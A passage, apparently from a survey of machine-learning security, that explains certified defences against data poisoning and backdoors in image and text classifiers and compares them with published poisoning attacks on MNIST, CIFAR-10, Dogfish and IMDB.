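where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With σ = 0.5 and one poisoned image, this is 38% for ε = 0.5, 68% for ε = 1 and 95% for ε = 2. Plain bagging would put all three at 100%.

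The MNIST experiments show the same pattern, although their certificates use a more refined calculation. At ε = 1, the noise made the certified radius substantially larger. At ε = 2, the result was almost the same as for plain bagging, which puts no limit on the changes. Without an attack, plain bagging was always more accurate because noise makes the images harder to learn from.

Noise works better with subsampling. If the developer trains every model on the whole dataset, the noise has to mask all the poisoned images at once, and the total distance for *m* of them is ε√*m*. For 600 poisoned MNIST images, this is more than 24 times the distance for one image. A subsample of 100 images contains, on average, only one of the 600.

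### Random labels

A developer facing an attacker who can change only labels can randomise the labels alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues adapted this idea from randomised smoothing, which defends against evasion by adding noise to the test image many times and taking a vote among the predictions. They treat training and prediction as one function whose input includes the training labels, and add the noise to those labels.

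With two classes, the developer flips each training label with probability *q*, trains a classifier on the altered labels and classifies the test image. The defended prediction is the answer that this procedure gives most often. Let *p* be the winner's share of the vote over all possible patterns of random flips. The prediction then stays the same for any attack that flips *r* labels, provided that

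*r* ≤ log(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / (2(1 − 2*q*) log(*q*/(1 − *q*))).

The proof compares the random labels that the developer would generate from the clean training set with those from the poisoned one. The two distributions differ only at the *r* labels that the attacker flipped, and since the developer flips labels as well, either distribution could have produced any given set of labels. A standard measure of the difference between distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, comes to

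*r*(1 − 2*q*) log((1 − *q*)/*q*).

A general result on smoothing guarantees that the winner stays the same if this divergence is at most −½ log(4*p*(1 − *p*)). Solving for *r* gives the formula.

More label noise reduces the effect of each adversarial flip. One flip adds 4.3 to the divergence at *q* = 0.0125, but only 0.08 at *q* = 0.4. However, noisier labels also produce worse classifiers and a less decisive vote.

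An exact calculation certifies about twice as many flips as this bound for the same vote, but the preparation it requires can take a lot of computation.

### Why sampling is not enough

The certified radius grows with the number of nines in *p*. The table gives the radius for *q* = 0.4. It also gives the number of classifiers a developer would have to train to establish *p* by sampling, if all the classifiers agreed and the developer accepted a failure probability of 0.001 for a single test image.

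| Winner's share *p* | Certified label flips | Classifiers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 34 | about 6,900 |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 76 | about 6.9 million |
| 1 − 10⁻³⁰ | 417 | about 7 × 10³⁰ |

In bagging, raising the vote share from 98% to 100% hardly changes the certified radius. With random labels, however, most of the possible radius requires a vote share closer to 100% than sampling can establish. A thousand unanimous classifiers would certify robustness to 22 label flips.

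Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore choose a classifier simple enough that they can calculate a bound on *p*. They first convert each image into a list of features with a method that does not use the suspect labels. They then fit a linear function of the features to the labels (0 or 1) by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors.

In least squares, the output for a test image is a weighted sum of the training labels. The classifier predicts class 1 if

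Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ ≥ ½,

where *y*ᵢ is the label of training image *i*. The weights *w*ᵢ depend on the features of the training images and the test image but not on the labels, so the developer can calculate them once. As Rosenfeld explains, retraining on a new set of random labels then takes no more than a new weighted sum.

Even that is unnecessary. The random flips are independent, so the sum consists of independent random terms with known distributions. The Chernoff inequality limits the probability that such a sum ends up on the wrong side of ½:

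P(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ ≤ ½) ≤ e^(*t*/2) Πᵢ E[e^(−*t* *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ)] for every *t* > 0.

A computer quickly finds the *t* that minimizes the right-hand side. Subtracting that minimum from 1 gives a lower bound on *p*, which goes into the formula for *r*. The calculation takes little more time than ordinary classification, and because it involves no sampling, the certificate holds with certainty. With more than two classes, the developer repeats the calculation for each pair.

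Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method also defends against clean-label attacks, since changing an image until it no longer fits its label is equivalent in theory to changing the label. The certificate does not seem to cover these attacks, because it assumes the images are fixed, and altering one of them can change the weights of all the labels.

### Results for label noise

For ten classes, a random flip replaces a label with one of the other nine, each equally likely, and the formula changes slightly. The table shows certified accuracy for the smallest noise level that Rosenfeld and colleagues list for each dataset.

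| Label flips | 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, *q* = 0.0125 | 56.93% | 52.12% | 42.92% | 33.33% | 24.46% |
| CIFAR-10, *q* = 0.012 | 71.80% | 62.34% | 44.93% | 25.20% | 12.01% |

Up to 200 flips, the defence does better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder. The features probably explain this. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues used SimCLR, a method that trains a deep network on unlabelled pictures, and reduced its output to 128 numbers per picture. For MNIST, they used 30 components from a much older linear technique. In Deep Partition Aggregation, small convolutional networks trained on about 50 MNIST images each averaged 77% accuracy, so a result of 57% with all 60,000 labels reflects the features more than label noise.

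On MNIST, bagging has much higher certified accuracy than label noise, even against a stronger attacker. Its certified accuracy is 91.1% with 100 poisoned points, which the attacker can modify in any way, including by flipping labels. Label noise has a certified accuracy of 52.12% with 100 label flips.

On CIFAR-10, the median certified radius is 175 flips, compared with 392 for Levine and Feizi's partition defence against label flips, whose base models are neural networks instead of linear classifiers. (Rosenfeld and colleagues give the noise level for the 175 flips as 0.12 in their text, but their detailed results fit 0.012.)

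The best noise levels are low because added noise shrinks the vote's margin long before it changes the winning class. When Rosenfeld and colleagues raised *q* from 0.012 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell only from 71.80% to 70.40% at one flip, but from 44.93% to 30.19% at 200 flips.

Low noise requires very decisive votes. At *q* = 0.012, a radius of 175 flips on CIFAR-10 requires the bound on the probability of a wrong vote to be below 10⁻⁹⁹¹. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent numbers that small, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a high-precision library. For *q* below 10⁻⁴, the calculation soon became too slow.

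Rose and Oprea combined label noise with bagging and pixel noise, for an attacker who can change both images and labels. Each training label kept its true value with probability 0.9. The combined method improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes. They suggest that an image remains recognisable when each pixel is slightly noisy, while a label is a single piece of information that the noise either preserves or destroys.

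### Guarantees from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits poisoning because it limits how much any one training example can influence a model. Training is ε-differentially private if it is random and changing one example multiplies the probability of any set of possible models by at most e^ε. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply this limit once for each poisoned point. If the attacker wants to lower the expected test accuracy, *r* poisoned points cannot push it below e^(−*r*ε) times its clean value. This guarantee weakens quickly as *r* grows. At ε = 0.3, ten poisoned points reduce it to 5% of the clean accuracy. It is also an average over random training runs, so it does not certify individual predictions. The attacks that Ma and colleagues tried did much less damage than the bound allows. Liu and others extended the approach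 to individual predictions in 2023, but *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that their analysis ignores how the possible influence on each training step grows with the number of poisoned points. The 2026 paper corrects this and derives tighter certificates for DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's effect on a step and adds noise to the result. It tracks the whole trade-off between privacy and failure probability through training, instead of summarising each step in one or two numbers. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave higher certified accuracy than the corrected version of the earlier analysis. The developer still has to train many models to estimate the vote, and the certificates weaken as training goes on because the poisoned points can influence the model again on every pass through the data.

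## Guarantees for models trained on all the data

A network trained on 50 or 1,000 pictures is usually a poor classifier, and the voting defences accept this in exchange for their guarantees. Other methods use models trained on the whole training set. Some researchers follow an ordinary training run and bound every effect an attacker could have had on it. Others add noise to all the training images, which helps against attackers who can change each picture only slightly. If the developer also adds noise to the test image, the guarantee can extend to backdoor triggers.

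### Carrying an interval through training

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training, which Sosnin and colleagues generalised in 2025. During training, the method stores an interval for each parameter alongside its ordinary value. The interval contains every value the parameter could have reached by that point if an attacker within the budget had poisoned the data. All intervals start with zero width because the attacker cannot change the starting weights.

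For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ. It outputs θ*x* for an input *x*, and predicts class +1 if the output is positive and −1 if it is negative. The training set has four examples, with inputs 1 and 2 labeled +1 and inputs −1 and −2 labeled −1. The loss is half the squared difference between output and label, so the gradient for one example is *x*(θ*x* − *y*), where *y* is the label. Each step subtracts 0.1 (the learning rate) times the average gradient over all four examples from θ. Training starts at θ = 0, and the attacker may flip one label.

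In the first step, the gradients are −1, −2, −1 and −2. Their average is −1.5, so clean training moves θ to 0.15. If the attacker flips the label of the input 2, its gradient changes from −2 to +2, the average becomes −0.5, and θ moves only to 0.05. No other flip gives a lower θ, so the interval now runs from 0.05 to 0.15.

The second step must allow for every θ in that interval. The average clean gradient is 2.5θ − 1.5, which lies between −1.375 and −1.125. A flip can add up to 1, so the gradient can be anywhere from −1.375 to −0.125. The new lower end is the old one minus 0.1 times the largest gradient, or 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.0625. The new upper end is the old one minus 0.1 times the smallest gradient, or 0.15 + 0.1375 = 0.2875.

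| Step | Values of θ that the attacker can really cause | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 to 0.150 | 0.050 to 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.088 to 0.263 | 0.063 to 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.116 to 0.347 | 0.041 to 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.137 to 0.410 | −0.015 to 0.562 |

After the fourth step, the interval includes negative values of θ, which would reverse every prediction, so none can be certified any more. But no single flip can push θ below zero, however long training lasts. The interval is too wide because its lower end is computed from the lowest θ and the gradient at the highest θ, and θ cannot have both values at once.

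If the interval has width *w* before a step, its width afterwards is

(1 + 2.5α)*w* + α*n*,

where α is the learning rate and *n* is the number of flips (at most two in this example). The first term makes the width grow exponentially with the number of steps. A second flip doubles the width at every step, from 0.58 to 1.15 after four steps. Doubling the learning rate instead gives a width of 1.63 after four steps, but the model also learns faster. Two steps at the higher rate bring clean training about as far as four at the lower one, and the width is then 0.50. With 400 examples in the same proportions, the contribution of each flip would be a hundred times smaller.

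### From one parameter to a network

For a neural network, the computer first bounds the output of every layer over all weights in their intervals. It then works backwards through the layers to bound each training example's gradient, and bounds the average gradient over the batch of *b* examples used in one training step. If the attacker can make limited changes to *n* examples, the computer adds the *n* largest gradient changes that poisoning could cause, separately for each weight.

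An attacker who can replace examples with anything at all could produce gradients of any size. The developer therefore has to clip them during training, so that no entry is above κ or below −κ. The upper bound on the average gradient is then

(sum of the *b* − *n* largest upper bounds + *n*κ) / *b*.

These bounds overestimate the attacker's power in two ways. The calculation allows a different choice of the *n* worst examples for each weight, although the worst examples for one weight are rarely the worst for another. It also allows *n* poisoned examples in every batch, so the certificate holds for an attacker limited to *n* in the whole dataset.

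To certify a prediction, the method bounds each class's score over all weights in the final intervals. The prediction is certified if the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class.

Training with intervals usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and produces a single model. On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues computed certificates against label flips in a few seconds, while Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models took about 20 hours. Sosnin and colleagues assumed that the images were clean and reduced each one to 32 numbers before training. Even so, partitioning gave higher certified accuracy at every number of flips, and the intervals outperformed label-noise smoothing only when there were few flips. Sosnin and colleagues attribute these results to the usual loss function for tasks with more than two classes, because its gradients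 are hard to bound tightly with intervals.

Their results on retinal scans give a better idea of what the method can do. They first trained a network to classify scans as normal or abnormal, leaving out scans of one rare abnormality. They then retrained only its last layer, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed the abnormality and might be poisoned. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, certified accuracy fell to the accuracy of the network before retraining. Beyond that point, a developer has no reason based on the guarantee to use the new scans. When the attacker could change pixels but not labels, certified accuracy fell to the same level at around 500 altered scans and a change of 0.02 per pixel.

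The bounds are looser for deeper and wider networks and tighter for larger batches. Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual to certify anything. The bounds also depend on the type of poisoning. In a small two-class example, five label flips widened them about as much as slight changes to 200 inputs, because a flip moves the label all the way from one class to the other.

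### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

An interval records the extremes of θ but not which flip leads to which value. A mixed-integer program keeps that information. It is an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value and others only whole numbers. For the one-parameter example, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label *i* and 0 otherwise. Each training step becomes an equation,

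θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (0.1/4) Σᵢ *x*ᵢ(θₜ*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ(1 − 2*s*ᵢ)),

with the added constraint that Σᵢ *s*ᵢ ≤ 1. The same *s*ᵢ appear in all four equations, so the attacker has to keep to one flip throughout. A solver that looks for the smallest and largest θ₄ finds 0.137 and 0.410, the true extremes.

Changes to an image need a variable for each pixel. The pixel can change by up to ε if *s*ᵢ = 1 and cannot change if *s*ᵢ = 0. A neural network also needs 0-or-1 variables to record whether each hidden neuron is active for each example in each step. Further constraints count the finished model's errors on the test images.

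A certification method is sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it gives every guarantee that is true. Abstract Gradient Training with intervals is sound but incomplete, as the fourth step of the example shows. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, from February 2026, describes the first method for standard gradient-based training that is both sound and complete, provided the solver has time to finish.

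Exact calculation takes much longer. Sosnin and colleagues compared interval arithmetic with the full mixed-integer program on a model with ten parameters and 128 training points, one of which could have a flipped label. The widths of the ten intervals added up to 339.7 with interval arithmetic, which took about two seconds, and 15.3 with the mixed-integer program, which took 54 minutes.

The 2026 experiments all use linear models, and none uses MNIST or CIFAR-10. The largest dataset has 320 training examples with ten features each, and the other two have 80 and 100 examples. On the dataset with 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack for up to five label flips. For six or more, it returned a sound but possibly loose bound. Earlier incomplete methods certified 0% of the test examples in all of these experiments, because each poisoned point has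 a large influence in a small dataset.

MNIST is far too large for the exact method. One pass over its 60,000 training images with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons would require three million binary variables for the neurons alone, and the time to solve such problems can grow exponentially with their size. For now, the method is more useful for measuring how far other certificates fall below the exact guarantee on small problems.

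### Noise on every training image

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, adapted randomised smoothing to attackers who add a faint pattern to some of the training images. The developer makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and trains a network on each. The networks then vote. Let *p*_A be a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and *p*_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. If δᵢ is the attacker's change to training image *i*, the prediction is safe as long as

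√(Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 99.9% and 0.1%, the radius is about 1.5.

The left-hand side is the total distance over the whole training set. If the attacker adds the same pattern to *r* images, the guarantee holds only if the pattern's size is below the radius divided by √*r*. RAB's largest reported radius on MNIST 1/7 is 2, so a pattern added to 1% of the training set (130 images) has to be smaller than about 0.18.

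RAB also takes a lot of computation, because each of the many networks trains on the full dataset. Weber and colleagues tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. For classifiers that label an image by its nearest neighbours in the training set, they found a way to calculate the vote exactly without sampling noise.

### Noise on subsamples

Later methods combine the noise with bagging, so that most of the poisoned images never reach a given model. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) draws a random subsample for each model and then changes each pixel to a different value with a fixed probability. It can randomise labels in the same way, and for backdoors it also randomises the test image. Its radius is a number of training examples, each with at most *s* values (pixels or the label) altered by any amount.

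The proof looks for the least robust classifier that would produce the observed vote. Suppose that the winner has 95% of the vote on clean data and that the random procedure can produce these training samples:

| Samples | Probability with clean data | Probability with poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group C | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the worst case, the winner gets its votes from the samples that poisoning makes least likely relative to clean data. These are all of group A, all of group B and half of group C. Their total probability is 0.95 with clean data and 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8 with poisoned data. The winner therefore keeps at least 80% of the vote, and the prediction is safe. Weber and colleagues derive the RAB formula from the same principle, the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

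Grouping the samples is the hard part of BagFlip, because there are exponentially many. Zhang and colleagues group them by how many poisoned examples they contain and by how much closer they are to the clean data than to the poisoned data. For *d* pixels and subsamples of size *k*, the calculation takes on the order of *d*³ + *k*²*d*² operations, or several billion for MNIST with *k* = 100. They report that BagFlip matches or beats earlier methods when the attacker does not change the test image, and beats them against backdoor attacks.

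Rose and Oprea wanted to avoid writing a new proof for every combination of noise and attack. They use f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. For each type of noise, they work out how far an attack can shift the distribution, then combine the results using general rules. The developer describes the attacker with four numbers: how many training images it can change, and how far it can move each training image, each label and the test image.

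With Gaussian noise, a trigger that moves the test image by up to ε′ raises the limit on how much *s* poisoned images, each moved by up to ε, can change a vote share. In the simplest version of the calculation, the limit becomes

2Φ(√(*s*ε² + ε′²) / 2σ) − 1.

The developer averages this over the possible values of *s*. With 600 poisoned MNIST images, *k* = 100, and σ = ε = 0.5, poisoning alone can change a vote share by at most 29 percentage points, and a trigger of size 0.5 alone by at most 38. Together they can change it by 50. A prediction that wins 90% of the vote to 10% tolerates any shift below 40 points, so it is certified against either change alone but not against both. Plain bagging could not certify it even without a trigger, because 63% of the subsamples contain at least one poisoned image.

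Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They tested clean-label backdoors on MNIST 1/7 that moved each poisoned training image and the test image by up to 1. RAB's certificates were worthless once more than 0.5% of the training set (65 images) was poisoned. The new method still certified over 45% of the test images with 2% (260 images) poisoned, a large improvement on RAB, but the constant classifier gets 52.5%.

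The framework reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly and computes them much faster when the attacker can change only a few pixels. It also covers attacks on both pixels and labels when the number of pixel values differs from the number of classes, as with black-and-white digits in ten classes. BagFlip cannot cover these cases because it uses the same random flips for pixels and labels.

### What a backdoor certificate compares

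Backdoor certificates differ in what they guarantee. RAB, by Weber and colleagues, compares a network trained with the attacker's patterns to one trained without them, using a test image that contains the trigger. If both networks assign the image to the same class, the patterns in the training set gave the attacker no advantage. The test image contains the trigger in both cases, so the trigger might still cause an unpoisoned network to misclassify it. Both training sets also keep any false labels, so RAB covers only part of the BadNets attack, which changes labels as well as images.

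Zhang and colleagues, like Rose and Oprea, compare the poisoned network's prediction for the triggered image with the clean network's prediction for the clean image. This comparison is closer to what a user would want to know, but the guarantee is harder to prove because the trigger itself must not change the prediction. A white patch of four pixels on a black background has size 2, and with σ = 0.5 the formula above would allow it to shift a vote share by 95 points without any poisoning. BagFlip suits such patches better because it counts them as four altered values regardless of their brightness.

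Abstract Gradient Training can also cover backdoors if it bounds the scores over all permitted test images as well as all weights. On the retinal scans, a change of 0.009 per pixel at test time was enough to bring certified accuracy below 50% even with no poisoned training data, so ordinary evasion is the first obstacle to a backdoor guarantee for that network.

### Why these radii need separate axes

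| Method | What the radius measures | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | Examples with limited changes, or replaced examples if gradients are clipped | One |
| Mixed-integer programming | Examples with limited changes, or replaced examples within a fixed range | One |
| RAB | Total distance over all training images | Many, each on all the data |
| BagFlip | Examples with at most *s* altered values each | Many, on noisy subsamples |
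| f-divergence framework | Examples that each move by at most ε | 1,000 to 10,000 in the experiments, on noisy subsamples |

Converting one of these radii into another usually leaves no guarantee. Replacing an MNIST image can change it by an ℓ2 distance of up to √784 = 28, so RAB's radius of 2 on MNIST 1/7 does not cover even one arbitrary replacement. RAB's radius can cover tiny changes to every image, but a certificate for hundreds of arbitrary insertions or deletions does not.

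Certified accuracy under label flips can be plotted on one axis for intervals, partitioning and label noise on MNIST, because a flip is the same unit in every method. For changes to pixels, a fair plot has to fix the distance ε that each image may move and show certified accuracy against the number of poisoned images. Rose and Oprea plot their results this way, with a separate curve for each ε. RAB's radius *R* can go on the same plot, since it covers fewer than (*R*/ε)² poisoned images. For *R* = 2, this is up to 399 images at ε = 0.1 and up to three at ε = 1.

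## Bounds on average error and what known attacks achieve

The 2017 certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues also covers a model trained on all the data, but it bounds only the average loss over the test distribution and does not guarantee the prediction for any single image. The same calculation produces an attack, so the paper shows the gap between the loss caused by the best known attack and the proven upper bound. For neural networks, researchers have had to design attacks separately, and this gap is much larger.

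### Bounding the worst average loss

The defender has *n* clean training points, and the attacker adds ε*n* poisoned ones. Before training an SVM, the defender deletes outliers with two filters, both based on the centre of each class (the average of its images). The sphere filter deletes points too far from the centre of their class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two centres. The points that pass both filters make up the feasible set *F*. In the simplest version, the defender knows the true class centres, so poisoning cannot shift the filters.

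Let ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) be the loss of a model θ on a picture *x* with label *y*. For any θ, define

U(θ) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + ε · max ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*),

where the sum runs over the clean training points and the maximum over all points in *F*. The first term is the average clean loss. The second is the budget times the highest loss that any feasible point can have.

Now let θ̂ be the model that the defender gets from the poisoned data. Its average clean loss cannot exceed U(θ), whichever θ one picks:

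- A loss is never negative, so the total loss of θ̂ on the clean points is at most its total loss on the clean and poisoned points together.
- Training picks θ̂ to minimise this combined total, so every other model θ has a combined total at least as high.
- Under a fixed θ, each of the ε*n* poisoned points adds at most the highest feasible loss. The combined total for θ, divided by *n*, is therefore at most U(θ).

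Suppose an SVM has an average clean loss of 0.03 and gives no feasible point a loss above 0.2. With ε = 0.3, U(θ) is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09, so no attack within the budget can raise the trained model's clean loss above 0.09. A misclassified image has an SVM loss of at least 1, so the model misclassifies at most 9% of the clean images.

Applying this result to test error requires two approximations. The first treats the loss on the clean training data as equal to the loss on new data, which fails if the model overfits. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the two losses are close for a suitably regularised model, one with a penalty or limit on the size of its weights. The second assumes that the defender trains on all the clean data, although the filters delete some of it. This should make little difference unless the filters remove important points, but it is not obviously harmless, since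 Steinhardt and colleagues give 30% of the data as an example of how much a filter might delete.

### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

Any θ gives a valid bound, so the defender wants the one with the smallest U(θ). The algorithm starts from an arbitrary model. In each of ε*n* steps, it finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, records that point, and adjusts the model to reduce U(θ). The smallest U(θ) found is the certificate, and the ε*n* recorded points can be used as an attack.

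Steinhardt and colleagues prove that if the defender trains on the recorded points, the resulting training loss is a lower bound on the worst case, and the gap between this loss and the certificate shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The proof requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training could get stuck. SVMs have a convex loss, but neural networks do not, so an attacker might steer a network's training into a bad local minimum, and the certificate's upper bound would no longer hold.

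### Results for the 2017 bound

Steinhardt and colleagues tested MNIST 1/7 and Dogfish. Dogfish is the task of telling dogs from fish in ImageNet photographs, with 1,800 training and 600 test images, each first turned into 2,048 numbers by a pretrained network. With known class centres and 30% poison (3,902 added points on MNIST 1/7), the certified error was at most 7% on MNIST 1/7 and 10% on Dogfish. The strongest attack they found reached an error of 4%.

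Two simpler attacks were less effective against the same filters. Adding copies of clean points with the opposite label was too weak, and a gradient method like the one Biggio and colleagues used in 2012 seemed to get stuck in local optima. A defender who had tested only against these two attacks would have overestimated the defence.

These results depend on knowing the true centres. A real defender has to estimate them from data that may include the poison. With estimated centres, the error on MNIST 1/7 reached 40% at the same budget of 30%, and on Dogfish it rose from 1% to 22%. The poisoned points shift the estimated centres, which rotates the line along which the slab filter measures distance and lets through points far outside the original feasible set. The 7% certificate remains correct, but it applies to a defence that nobody can deploy. At budgets of up to 5%, the worst-case training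 loss on MNIST 1/7 was at most 0.12 even with estimated centres, and Steinhardt and colleagues consider the dataset safe in that range.

Text was much easier to poison. The IMDB dataset contains 25,000 training reviews, labelled positive or negative and represented by counts of 89,527 distinct words. Adding 3% poison (750 reviews) raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender knew the true centres. Most of the words are irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so they enlarge the feasible set without moving the class centres further apart. The bound was also looser for text, partly because the certificate ignores the restriction that word counts must be whole numbers.

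### Why an average guarantee is not certified accuracy

An error of at most 7% at 3,902 poisoned points does not imply a certified accuracy of 93%, because the 2017 bound applies to an attacker who must use one poisoned training set for all test images, whereas under certified accuracy the attacker can choose a new one for each image.

On the 2,163 test images of MNIST 1/7, an error of 7% means about 151 misclassified images, and the bound does not identify them. If an attacker could use the 3,902 points to change the prediction on any one image, but only one at a time, certified accuracy at that budget would be zero while the average error would barely change.

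The 2017 guarantee is closer to the collective certificates for ensembles, which also count how many predictions survive a single shared attack. But those certificates hold for a given set of test images and a classifier that the developer has trained. The 2017 bound depends on its two approximations, covers only inserted points, and must be computed on clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for judging a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

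### Attacks that get past outlier removal

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five outlier filters, each of which deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three deleted points with a high training loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points that did not fit the main patterns of variation in the data. All five had to work from the poisoned dataset, and the attacker could add at most 3% poisoned data.

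None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters, so testing against published attacks alone would have made the filters look effective. They then designed three attacks to get past them, and counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error substantially whichever filter the defender used.

The table gives their results at 3% poison, and the rise in error that *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* reports for the best attacks on SVMs with no filter. Enron is a collection of emails sorted into spam and legitimate mail.

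| Dataset | Error without poison | Error despite the filters | Rise in error with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged | under 4 points |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | 8% | about 9 points |
| Enron | 2.9% | 24% | over 30 points |
| IMDB | 11.9% | 29% | not tested |

The filters help, but on three of the four datasets most of the damage remains or error still rises substantially. Robustness depends more on the dataset than on the filter. Linear classifiers resist poisoning well when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker has only a small range of permissible points, as with some pairs of digits.

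The attacks work partly by clustering the poisoned points so that none stands out, which need not make the attacks weaker. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a two-class SVM with a fixed, convex feasible set for each class, copies of only two distinct points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied attack of the same size could.

Some standard precautions also failed. Deleting points with a high loss is not enough, because the attacker can choose points that the poisoned model fits well. Stronger regularisation can make the attack more effective even though it limits the influence of each training point, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points without changing its predictions elsewhere.

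These attacks do not contradict the 2017 certificate. The error on MNIST 1/7 barely rose at 3% poison, which is within the range the certificate covers. At 30%, the gradient-based attack by Koh and colleagues raised that error by only 7.5 points, while the 2017 attack raised it by 39. Koh and colleagues suggest that they may have tuned or initialised the newer attack poorly, or that its method may not suit large budgets. Anyone who ran only the newer attack would have thought the defence several times stronger than it is.

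### Label flips aimed at one image at a time

Comparing an attack with a certified accuracy curve requires attacking each test image separately. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this with label flips. They took neural networks trained on clean data, retrained only the last layer on the altered labels, and recorded how many flips it took to change the prediction for each test image.

For more than 99% of the Dogfish test images, flipping at most 23 training labels (1.3%) was enough to cause a misclassification. The table compares the undefended network with the label-noise defence at its lowest noise level.

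| Label flips | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended: accuracy after the attack | 93.67% | 29.33% | 0.50% | 0% | 0% |
| Defended: certified accuracy | 89.50% | 86.67% | 80.83% | 71.50% | 51.67% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attacks rudimentary and expect that others could improve on them. Stronger attacks would only widen the defended classifier's lead at ten or more flips.

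On MNIST 1/7, the undefended network withstood more flips. It still classified 91.63% of the images correctly after 100 flips, slightly more than the defence's best certified accuracy at that point (89.18%), but only 15.03% after 1,000. These figures therefore leave it unclear whether the defence makes the classifier more robust to small attacks on this task or only makes its robustness provable.

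Attacking the defended classifier is simpler because its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so an attacker can use the weights to find the label flips that move the sum furthest towards the wrong class. On MNIST 1/7, accuracy after this attack was less than ten percentage points above certified accuracy, and the difference shrank as the noise level fell. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the Chernoff inequality, which overestimates the probability of a wrong vote. They expect the true robustness to be nearer the upper bound given by accuracy after the attack, because the attack is the best possible against the idealised vote.

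### Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 networks

No comparable calculation identifies the best attack on an ordinary neural network. The attacker would have to work out how each change to a training picture affects the whole of training, so all practical attacks rely on approximations. Their reported success also depends heavily on the experimental set-up, as Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) showed in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*

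Researchers first re-created the original experiments for four well-known attacks on CIFAR-10 networks and measured success rates of 69% to 92%. They then changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, had been tested without data augmentation and with a training algorithm that few developers use for such networks. Under more usual training, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of convex polytope fell from 88% to 19%. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target picture was a mirror image of the one the attacker had planned for. This is a serious limitation because an attacker trying to get a bag past a scanner, for example, usually cannot know exactly how the bag will appear in the picture.

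Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore proposed a standard benchmark. The attacker may alter 500 CIFAR-10 training images (1% of the total), changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Target images are chosen at random, and each result is an average over 100 trials. A trial succeeds only if the network assigns the target to the attacker's chosen class. A separate test covers transfer learning, in which the developer keeps a network pretrained on other images and trains only a new last layer. The training set for that layer has 2,500 images, of which 25 are poisoned.

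| Attack | Original set-up | Transfer learning, network known to attacker | Transfer learning, network unknown | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% |
| Bullseye polytope | not re-created | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
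| Gradient matching | not re-created | not tested | not tested | 26.0% |

Only gradient matching, the attack by Geiping and colleagues, had much success against networks trained from scratch. It succeeded in 26% of 100 trials, with a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. The other attacks scored low in the last column partly because several of them were designed for transfer learning.

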